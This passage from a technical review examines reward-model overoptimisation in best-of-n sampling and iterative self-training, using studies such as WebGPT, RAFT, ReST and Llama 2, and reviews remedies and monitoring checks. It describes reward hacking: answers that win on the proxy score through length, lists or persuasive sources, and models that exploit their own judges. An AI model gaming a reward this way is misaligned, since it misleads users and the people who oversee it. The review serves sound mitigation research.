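Citations made the raters' job easier, since checking a claim against a quotation takes less expertise than checking whether it is true. But they also meant that a system can earn a high score by picking sources that raters will find convincing instead of a fair selection. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in their system's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, the best-of-64 system answered that the power of thought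 can make a wish come true.

To rely less on the researchers' own criteria, one WebGPT evaluation removed the citations and used new raters with minimal instructions. These raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. That is good evidence that the whole system was useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the answers were compared with Reddit's and not the base model's.

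### Selection and fine-tuning with the same image scores

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, came close to the side-by-side comparison that is missing for language models. They applied the same reward models to the image generator Stable Diffusion v2.1 in three ways:

- best-of-n sampling, with n = 16, 64 and 256;
- one round of reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which they generated 100 images per prompt, kept the top 10 and weighted those by score;
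- reinforcement learning with a policy-gradient method.

The raters compared reward models only within each procedure, so the study doesn't show whether people would have preferred the selected images or those from the fine-tuned generator.

The study offers indirect evidence through TextNorm, the team's own reward model, which they tuned on human labels. The labelers mainly judged whether an image matched its prompt and considered image quality only when it was poor enough to affect the match, so TextNorm had a known gap in judging quality. After reward-weighted fine-tuning with TextNorm, raters found that images matched their prompts better than the original generator's and were of similar or slightly better quality. Reinforcement learning improved the match even more but lowered quality. With best-of-n sampling, TextNorm beat the two strongest rival scores on match, with little or no loss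 of quality.

Kim and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, the more powerful optimiser, reduced quality to improve the match. If so, the same systematic error did more damage under reinforcement learning than under either form of selection. But the team didn't equalise the strength of the three procedures, and errors couldn't compound over a single round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also depended on the reward model twice, because the team used its scores to choose which checkpoint to keep.

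Best-of-n sampling also visibly harmed image quality when the reward model was weaker. In the examples that Kim and colleagues show, images chosen using BLIP-2, a general model of how well text and images match, got worse as n rose. Some images chosen using CLIP, a similar model, became less realistic.

### RAFT: ten rounds that fell short of one selection

For RAFT, Dong and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model whose answers had an average proxy reward of 0.77. Training on the best of K = 32 answers raised the average to 2.29, where it levelled off, typically after 10 to 12 rounds. The answers that people had preferred in the original dataset averaged 1.87.

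If each round had reproduced its winners exactly, ten rounds would have been equivalent to choosing the best of about 10¹⁵ samples. But a single best-of-32 selection from the starting model averaged 3.43, so ten or more rounds of actual training delivered only a little over half the gain that one exact round would have. Sampling settings may account for part of the difference, but hardly all of it. The calculated takeovers in the section on repeated retraining are therefore a worst case for how fast errors spread through whole outputs. They are less informative about simple features such as length.

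Seven people compared the K = 32 model's answers with those of three other models on 100 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The K = 32 model's answers averaged 156 in length, in the units of the third column.

| Opponent of the K = 32 model | Its proxy reward | Its answer length | People: win–lose–tie | GPT-4: win–lose–tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, stronger KL penalty | 2.08 | 128 | 66–14–20 | 65–32–3 |
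| PPO, weaker KL penalty | 2.16 | 125 | 44–32–24 | 69–28–3 |
| RAFT with K = 8 | 2.14 | 146 | 40–24–36 | 48–37–15 |

People preferred the model with the higher proxy reward in every comparison, and the margin was widest where the gap in proxy reward was widest. The second result could be due to chance, since 44 wins to 32 is a small lead.

Length could also explain these results, because the winner wrote the longer answers each time. It can't fully explain the human ratings, since the K = 32 model's narrowest win with human raters was over the opponent with the shortest answers. GPT-4's margins, however, fall in the same order as the length gaps. Three comparisons are too few to prove that GPT-4 rewarded length, but they are a reason not to treat a strong model as a neutral substitute for people.

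These ratings compare models with one another at the end of training. They don't show whether people preferred the final model to the starting one, or would have preferred one from an earlier round.

### ReST: a second round that people did not reward

Gulcehre and colleagues found that a second round of sampling and training raised the proxy reward further. When they drew a new batch of translations from a model already improved by ReST and trained again, the reward rose from 77.8 to 83.1 on a German-to-English benchmark and by 0.8 points on an internal English-to-Chinese one.

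Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, seeing each ReST translation next to one from the starting model. Every ReST variant clearly beat the starting model. But the raters ranked the variants differently from the reward model. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that a single batch was best by human ratings, even though more batches kept raising the reward model's score.

That is overoptimisation without net harm. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that it happens because the reward model becomes less accurate as the translations move away from the kind it was trained on. They didn't test this directly, and the variants they compared also differed in their training objectives. One variant with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model did well with the human raters, which fits their explanation.

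PPO seems to have amplified the reward model's errors more than ReST did on this task. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points while the proxy reward rose. ReST's BLEU score did not change.

Gulcehre and colleagues also combined the two procedures. After three training steps on one batch, best-of-200 sampling reached the highest possible proxy reward and outscored the human reference translations. They measured this combination only by proxy reward, and given the rankings above, a high score from this reward model is weak evidence that readers would have judged the translations better than the references.

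### Llama 2: new reward models and lost rhymes

Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model Llama 2 on human preferences. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the first four used only self-training on the highest-scoring of K samples, and the team added PPO after that. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples, and the smaller models learned from its selected answers. The team kept collecting new human comparisons, so each round could use a better reward model than the last.

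The team worried about Goodhart's law, so it also tracked a second, more general reward model trained on public data. The two reward models did not diverge, and the team suggests that repeated updates may have prevented this. That is plausible, since new comparisons can correct the reward model's errors on the kind of answer the language model has recently learned to write. But the language model, the prompts and the reward model all changed between versions, so it is unclear which change mattered.

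Llama 2's win rate against ChatGPT depended on the judge. It was highest when Llama 2's own reward model was the judge, and lower with GPT-4, though still above 60% for the latest version. Human raters, on a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, for a win rate of 52% if a tie counts as half a win. The raters often disagreed with one another, especially when two models were about equally good. Their prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, so their ratings would not have shown a decline in those abilities.

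The third version did get worse than earlier ones at writing poems that rhyme. The team had trained it only on samples from the second version, and they report, without figures, that the problem went away when they added the best samples from all earlier versions. The reward model may not have been at fault, since a model can lose a skill that few training samples exercise while it learns other things. Best-of-n sampling might fail to pick a rhyming poem, but it can't make the model forget how to write one because it doesn't change the model's weights.

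Meta kept the same basic method for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using a reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 samples, then fine-tuning on the chosen samples. In later rounds, the team also added instructions about tone, style and formatting to the prompts used for sampling. This gives developers some control over style that doesn't depend on which styles the reward model scores highly.

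Other researchers have removed the separate reward model and let the language model grade its own answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that models in self-rewarding loops learn to exploit their own judges. They also note that outsiders know how leading laboratories practise self-improvement only from what the laboratories publish. The public record probably looks better than the practice, because laboratories would be much less likely to report a run that went wrong and was never fixed. The lost rhymes, for example, appear in a report on a successful model, alongside the remedy.

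### Retraining when no reward selects the samples

The second batch in ReST and the third version of Llama 2 raise the same question: does the damage come from selecting on a flawed reward, or from retraining a model on its own outputs? Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, provide something close to a control. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.)

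The researchers gave language models one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or superstitious optimism, by fine-tuning on a small set of examples. In each cycle that followed, the current model answered a set of prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on all of the answers, without scoring or filtering them. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its rating rose at least 15 points above the initial level in the fourth cycle or later.

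Amplification was rare. In the version where models wrote free-form documents, it occurred in 12 of 270 runs. In the question-and-answer version, superstitious optimism grew when the initial set had 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. Ten repeats of a run in which it grew, with the same starting point but different random draws, all failed to reproduce the growth. Flattery was easier to reproduce, growing in five of ten repeats. With 250 or 1,000 samples per cycle, a trait the researchers call "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone, stayed about as strong as it began.

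Theory predicts this pattern. Without selection, an exact copy behaves like the original, and small samples add drift in no particular direction. Where amplification did occur, the models' output usually degenerated as well, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

Amplification became common when Roe and colleagues switched to direct preference optimisation. In each cycle, they started from the latest weights and trained the model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. This favored whatever distinguished the current model from the original, which was mainly the trait, even though no reward model was involved. When they started every cycle from the original model instead, the traits mostly stopped growing.

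The control is imperfect because Roe and colleagues used small datasets, 12 test questions per trait and a language model as the judge, and they never ran the same loop with a reward model choosing the samples. RAFT and ReST also continue from the latest model, whereas the plain fine-tuning loop here restarted each time. Still, given these results, ordinary retraining alone is unlikely to strengthen a habit such as flattery or long-windedness. If such a habit grows steadily over several rounds of self-training, the reward model that picks the samples is the first cause to suspect. The reward model need not be the cause when a skill fades, as Llama 2's rhyming did, since many of the traits in these experiments faded without one.

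## Trials of remedies

Known remedies either weaken selection by giving the highest scores less weight or try to correct the scores. Weaker selection protects against any error at the top of the ranking, but it gives up some real improvement. Corrections keep that improvement but only work on errors they can detect. Researchers have tested most remedies on best-of-n sampling or PPO and few on self-training, so some of the conclusions below about self-training rest on calculation.

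### Choosing how strongly to select

The cheapest remedy for best-of-n sampling is to stop at the right n. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called HedgeTune for finding it:

1. Draw outputs from the base model and score them with the reward model.
2. Convert each score to a rank among the outputs for the same prompt.
3. Get the true reward of these outputs from people, or from a judge too expensive for everyday use.
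4. Solve for the n at which one more sample would stop raising the average true reward.

The method can also tune *soft best-of-n* sampling, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. With λ = 0, all n outputs are equally likely to be picked, and with a very large λ, the method is ordinary best-of-n. If each of the five egg answers is drawn once, ordinary best-of-n returns answer C, which has a true reward of −0.5. With λ = 0.7, soft best-of-n returns C only 43% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.51. The best λ is the one at which proxy and true reward are no longer correlated among the returned answers.

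A third version, *Best-of-Poisson*, sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Its outputs almost match those of exponential weighting, with a gap of at most 0.007 nats when both reach the same average rank. A developer can therefore imitate KL penalties of many strengths without training a model for each.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only at the top of its range, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. When the faulty range was the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. In a second test, with a gold reward model, a well-chosen n or λ kept the gold reward at its peak. The researchers had the true reward of every output, so these tests show how much the right setting helps but not how few labels a developer needs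 to find it.

Labelling random outputs is an inefficient way to find that setting. Because best-of-50 sampling mostly returns outputs from the top few percent, 1,000 random labels give only about as much information as 40 labels on outputs it would return. Labelling more of the top-ranked outputs and correcting for the oversampling in the calculation works better.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

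A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike its training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of such outputs. They have the language model answer a set of training questions, then train a small network, without labels, to predict the features of those answers, which are the numbers the reward model's early layers compute from each one. The network predicts well on the kind of answer it trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar answer. When the system chooses among n samples, it subtracts a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from each score.

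They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples per question. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell below shows the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
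| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline at large n and raised the peak. On the two harder sets it worked best with no reward model. This is good evidence that typical answers are safer than high-scoring ones when the reward model is poor, but it also means that the penalty did not make the reward model's scores useful there. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In an example that Yu and colleagues show, the answer with the highest reward was long, wrong, and not in the required format for the final number, and the penalty moved it from first place to 996th out of 1,000.

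Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% with features from a randomly initialised network, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's own features. Larger networks that predicted the features more accurately did slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

The penalty cannot catch reward model errors on familiar outputs. If the base model often writes long, confident guides, answer C looks normal. In self-training, if the network were retrained each round on the model's new answers, the model's newest habits would also count as familiar, so developers should probably keep training the network on answers from the base model.

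Jinnai and colleagues measure an answer's unfamiliarity by its average similarity in meaning to the other n − 1 samples. Their variant of best-of-n adds a bonus for this similarity, which disfavors outliers. It outperformed plain best-of-n in a wide range of settings with up to 128 samples. A penalty based on an answer's probability mostly failed to help. Probability is a poor guide to meaning, since "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as completely different outputs.

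The number of comparisons generally grows with the square of n, which Yu and colleagues raise as an objection. But Jinnai and colleagues use cosine similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). An answer's average similarity to the others can be computed from the average of the normalised embeddings, so the computation need only grow in proportion to n.

### Limiting the advantage of an extreme score

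The variants of Huang and colleagues and of Sriraman and Block let a developer raise n without making selection ever stricter. Huang and colleagues penalise the chi-squared divergence from the base model, another measure of how far the outputs have moved. Ideally, each output then gets a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and outputs scoring below the cut-off get none. Above the cut-off, weight therefore grows linearly with the score, unlike in exponential weighting.

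Sriraman and Block go further and give every output above the cut-off the same weight. Their method draws N samples and returns a random one from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number the developer chooses. When N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-n. When N is larger, drawing more samples identifies the top 1/M of the base model's outputs more accurately but doesn't make the selection stricter.

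The earlier example, in which a string of odd tokens made up 0.1% of outputs and always scored highest, shows this effect. True reward under plain best-of-n peaked at 1.90 near n = 50 and fell to −1.97 at n = 1,000. With M = 50, a draw of 1,000 leaves 20 candidates, one of which is bad on average, so the system returns a bad output 5% of the time. The average true reward is about 2.1 and stays there if the system draws more samples.

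That is only slightly better than plain best-of-50 and uses 20 times as many samples. Sriraman and Block likewise note that M in their own method needs tuning just as n does, so they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless a developer wants to raise N freely. They also report that in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, well-tuned plain best-of-n mostly either beat the chi-squared variant or did about as well with fewer samples. Yu and colleagues read those experiments the same way. Adam Block is an author of all three papers, so this is more a change of emphasis than outside criticism.

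The variants' advantage is to make a mistake in setting N harmless. They still require a good choice of M, which takes the same kind of labels as choosing n.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores cancels some of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same gold-labelled comparisons, starting from the same pretrained model but with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

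In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, all three ways of combining an ensemble's scores (the mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement) improved the final gold reward by about 30% over a single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The minimum and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimisation. The mean still showed some with noisy labels, because one member's large mistake can outweigh four sensible scores.

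Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. However, both rules require five reward models to score every sample.

These results look better than those from human preference data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs chose different samples as the best of 16 more than half the time.

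Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. When they were used to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, ensembles also reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

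Training on comparisons does not determine the overall level of a reward model's scores for a prompt, so the minimum or median score across the reward models in an ensemble means little unless their levels match. Eisenstein and colleagues aligned these levels by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

All members of the ensemble shared the errors that remained. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member scored these changes highly, so neither averaging the scores nor penalizing disagreement could flag them.

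Shared errors limit how much averaging an ensemble of reward models can help. In the earlier case of normal noise with the same variance as true reward, a single reward model achieves 71% of the gain of a perfect one. Five members with fully independent errors achieve 91%. If the members share half of the error variance, five achieve only 79%, and even an infinitely large ensemble achieves only 82%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general version of this argument and warns that members fine-tuned from one base model may all develop the same flawed preferences. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes shared errors that are harmless because they shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, and so cannot change the selection, from those that depend on the answer and survive averaging.

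In self-training, an ensemble of reward models can protect against a bias peculiar to one member, such as a bias toward bullet points that came from its random seed. Errors that no feature of the response predicts are already averaged out by retraining. An ensemble can't protect against a bias toward length that all the members learned from the same comparisons, which is the kind of error that repeated rounds compound.

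### Fixed references and original data

Repeated rounds let a model move a little further from its starting point each time. A fixed reference limits the total. Suppose each round maximises the average score minus two penalties, one of strength $\beta_m$ for moving away from the latest model and one of strength $\beta_f$ for moving away from the base model. If the latest model is the base model weighted by $e^{sr}$, the next one has

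$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{\beta_m s + 1}{\beta_m + \beta_f}$$

The fixed penalty makes s approach $1/\beta_f$ instead of growing by $1/\beta_m$ every round. In the egg example with both strengths at 1, answer C never exceeds 51% of the outputs, whereas it reached 81% in three rounds with the moving reference alone.

Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on image generators. They slowed the moving reference and added a penalty for departing from the original model, with a stronger penalty for samples that already scored well. After training for legible text, the generator reached 92% text accuracy, and its general quality score was 0.87, the same as before training. Quality had fallen sharply under DiffusionNFT, which lacks the penalty for departing from the original model, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Strengthening the penalty delayed the rise in reward.

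Plain self-training has no such penalty, but developers can mix original data into every round. As calculated earlier, when each round trains on the best of 4, a rare, top-scoring error stays rare if four fifths of the training data comes from the base model. But even with a perfect reward model and normally distributed true reward, that mixture settles at a gain of about 0.29 standard deviations, whereas a single exact round on the winners alone gains 1.03. Keeping good human-written answers in the pool should reduce the gain less, because they can be better than what the base model writes.

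Resetting the weights to the base model each round gives weaker protection, because the training samples come from the latest model and carry over any pattern that the reward model still scores highly.

Fewer rounds reduce every error that compounds and cost nothing. Finding the right number takes true-reward labels, as finding the right n does.

### Alternating between rewards

Retraining on a single reward also makes outputs less varied. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, propose choosing between two rewards at random for each selection, using the first with probability q. They prove that the model can then keep both kinds of high-reward output, in shares close to q and 1 − q. This requires that the two kinds are clearly separate, that neither reward gives too high a score to the outputs the other scores highest, and that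 the share of all other outputs shrinks each round.

They tested this on the small-image task that Ferbach and colleagues had used, with rewards that each favored one class of object. With one reward, almost all variety disappeared. With two equally likely rewards, the entropy of the classes (a measure of variety) rose from 0.03 to 1.10, and with five it reached 1.69, while a standard measure of image quality improved. When one of two rewards was used for at least 70% of the selections, the entropy stayed close to its level with a single reward.

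This remedy preserves variety but may also preserve errors. Suppose one reward model overrates egg answer C as before, while a second scores C correctly but gives the bare answer "Twelve minutes." a score of 3. Both score the other answers correctly. If retraining alternates between them, with exponential weights and β = 1, the model eventually gives each of the two wrong answers half the time, for a true reward of −0.75. If the two scores are averaged instead, the correct answer B ranks first and retraining converges on it, for a true reward of 2.0. Alternation therefore suits reward models that reflect legitimate differences in taste, while averaging suits those that make different mistakes.

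### New comparisons between rounds

A developer can also collect new human comparisons of answers from the current model and use them to train a new reward model. People then judge the outputs on which the old reward model had begun to fail.

Gao and colleagues predicted how much this should help. Their formula for PPO gives a gold reward of $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. If k reward models in turn each cover a distance of d/k, the total is

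$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Refreshing the reward model therefore adds βd ln k to the gold reward, where k is the number of reward models used. With the invented PPO coefficients used earlier (α = 0.26, β = 0.1), using four reward models instead of one would raise the gold reward from 0.50 to 1.18 at the distance where it peaks with one. New reward models do not reduce the part of the error that α reflects, which acts like independent noise.

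The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues warn that it must fail above some k, because the formula for a single run breaks down at very short distances. The derivation also implies, implausibly, that the highest reachable gold reward becomes k times as high, so that the tenth reward model contributes as much as the first.

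*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest experimental test, which ran four iterations of PPO on a 410-million-parameter model. In each iteration, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied new preferences on 1,000 instructions. With the first reward model, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth iteration, it stayed positive beyond that point. However, most versions improved little after the third iteration and some overoptimisation remained, so the assumption of constant coefficients looks too optimistic.

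Training each reward model on the comparisons from all iterations so far worked best, partly because it used more data. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, with no more comparisons than it had. Fresh comparisons must therefore help even when the amount of data doesn't increase. Averaging the successive reward models brought no clear gain over using the latest, except with larger reward models.

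Results depended heavily on where each iteration started, and restarting from the base model was the most reliable choice. When PPO continued from the latest model, it never recovered from the damage of the early iterations, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This complicates the prediction, because adding up distances only makes sense if each iteration continues from the last. Interpolating between old and new weights led to recovery on average, but not in the worst runs.

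The formula does not carry over directly to self-training, because under exact retraining on best-of-n winners, roughly the KL divergence adds up from round to round, not its square root. The practical lessons of keeping the old comparisons and refreshing the reward model before damage occurs probably still apply.

### Training and selecting with the same reward model

A developer may train a model on high-reward samples and then use best-of-n sampling when the model answers. If both steps use the same reward model and training exactly reproduces the distribution of best-of-m samples, the result is equivalent to choosing the best of m × n samples from the original model.

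Two settings that are safe separately can therefore be harmful together. In the odd-token example, three rounds of training on the best of 4 give a true reward of 1.89, and best-of-16 sampling from the base model gives 1.66. Best-of-16 sampling from the trained model is equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 from the base model, which gives −2.04. Real training is less exact, so the combined effect should be weaker. In WebGPT, the training step used PPO, and adding it to best-of-n sampling brought hardly any benefit.

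Using a second reward model to choose the answer can break this link. If that model ranks the odd strings last and is otherwise accurate, the true reward of the combination rises to about 3.2, but nothing improves if it shares the first model's error.

Eisenstein and colleagues used other reward models to re-score the best-of-n winners. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that had selected the winners scored them clearly higher than models from different runs did. But the models from different runs also gave higher scores to lists and longer answers, because they had been trained on the same comparisons. To be independent, a second reward model should therefore differ from the first in both its pretrained base and its preference data. Once a system uses the second model to select answers, that model can no longer serve as an independent check on them.

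### Detecting trouble

All of these remedies have a setting that can be wrong, and proxy reward cannot reveal it. A developer can check either procedure with a modest number of labels:

1. Set aside a fixed list of prompts that play no part in training.
2. At each n, or before each round of training, collect the winners for these prompts. These are the outputs that best-of-n sampling would return or that the next round would imitate.
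3. Mix them with outputs from the base model, hide the scores and sources, and have people or a strict check label each output as acceptable or not.
4. Record the winners' precision, the share that are acceptable, next to their average proxy reward.
5. If precision falls while proxy reward rises, return to the previous n or the previous round's model.

Labelling the winners before training on them gives warning of errors one round early. In the odd-token example, the bad output makes up 1.6% of what the model writes after two rounds but 6.2% of the winners for the third. About 290 labels per setting are enough to detect a drop in precision from 80% to 70% four times out of five. Detecting smaller drops takes many more labels. Catching rare but severe failures also requires severity ratings, because precision counts a slightly poor answer and a dangerous one equally.

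The labels should not come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues saw less overoptimisation when they judged their models with a larger reward model of that kind than when they used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Average scores can also hide problems at the high end of the reward distribution. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold reward and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence, even in later iterations where the averages stayed close.

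With a verifier, precision can also fall because a larger n adds answers to harder prompts, so the developer should also compare precision on the prompts that had an accepted answer at both values of n.

A developer can spot some warning signs without labels by measuring simple features, such as length, lists, stock phrases or missing final answers, in both the selected samples and the base model's outputs. If the share of outputs containing lists rose from 8% to 50%, for example, the change would be obvious before anyone had decided whether readers liked lists.
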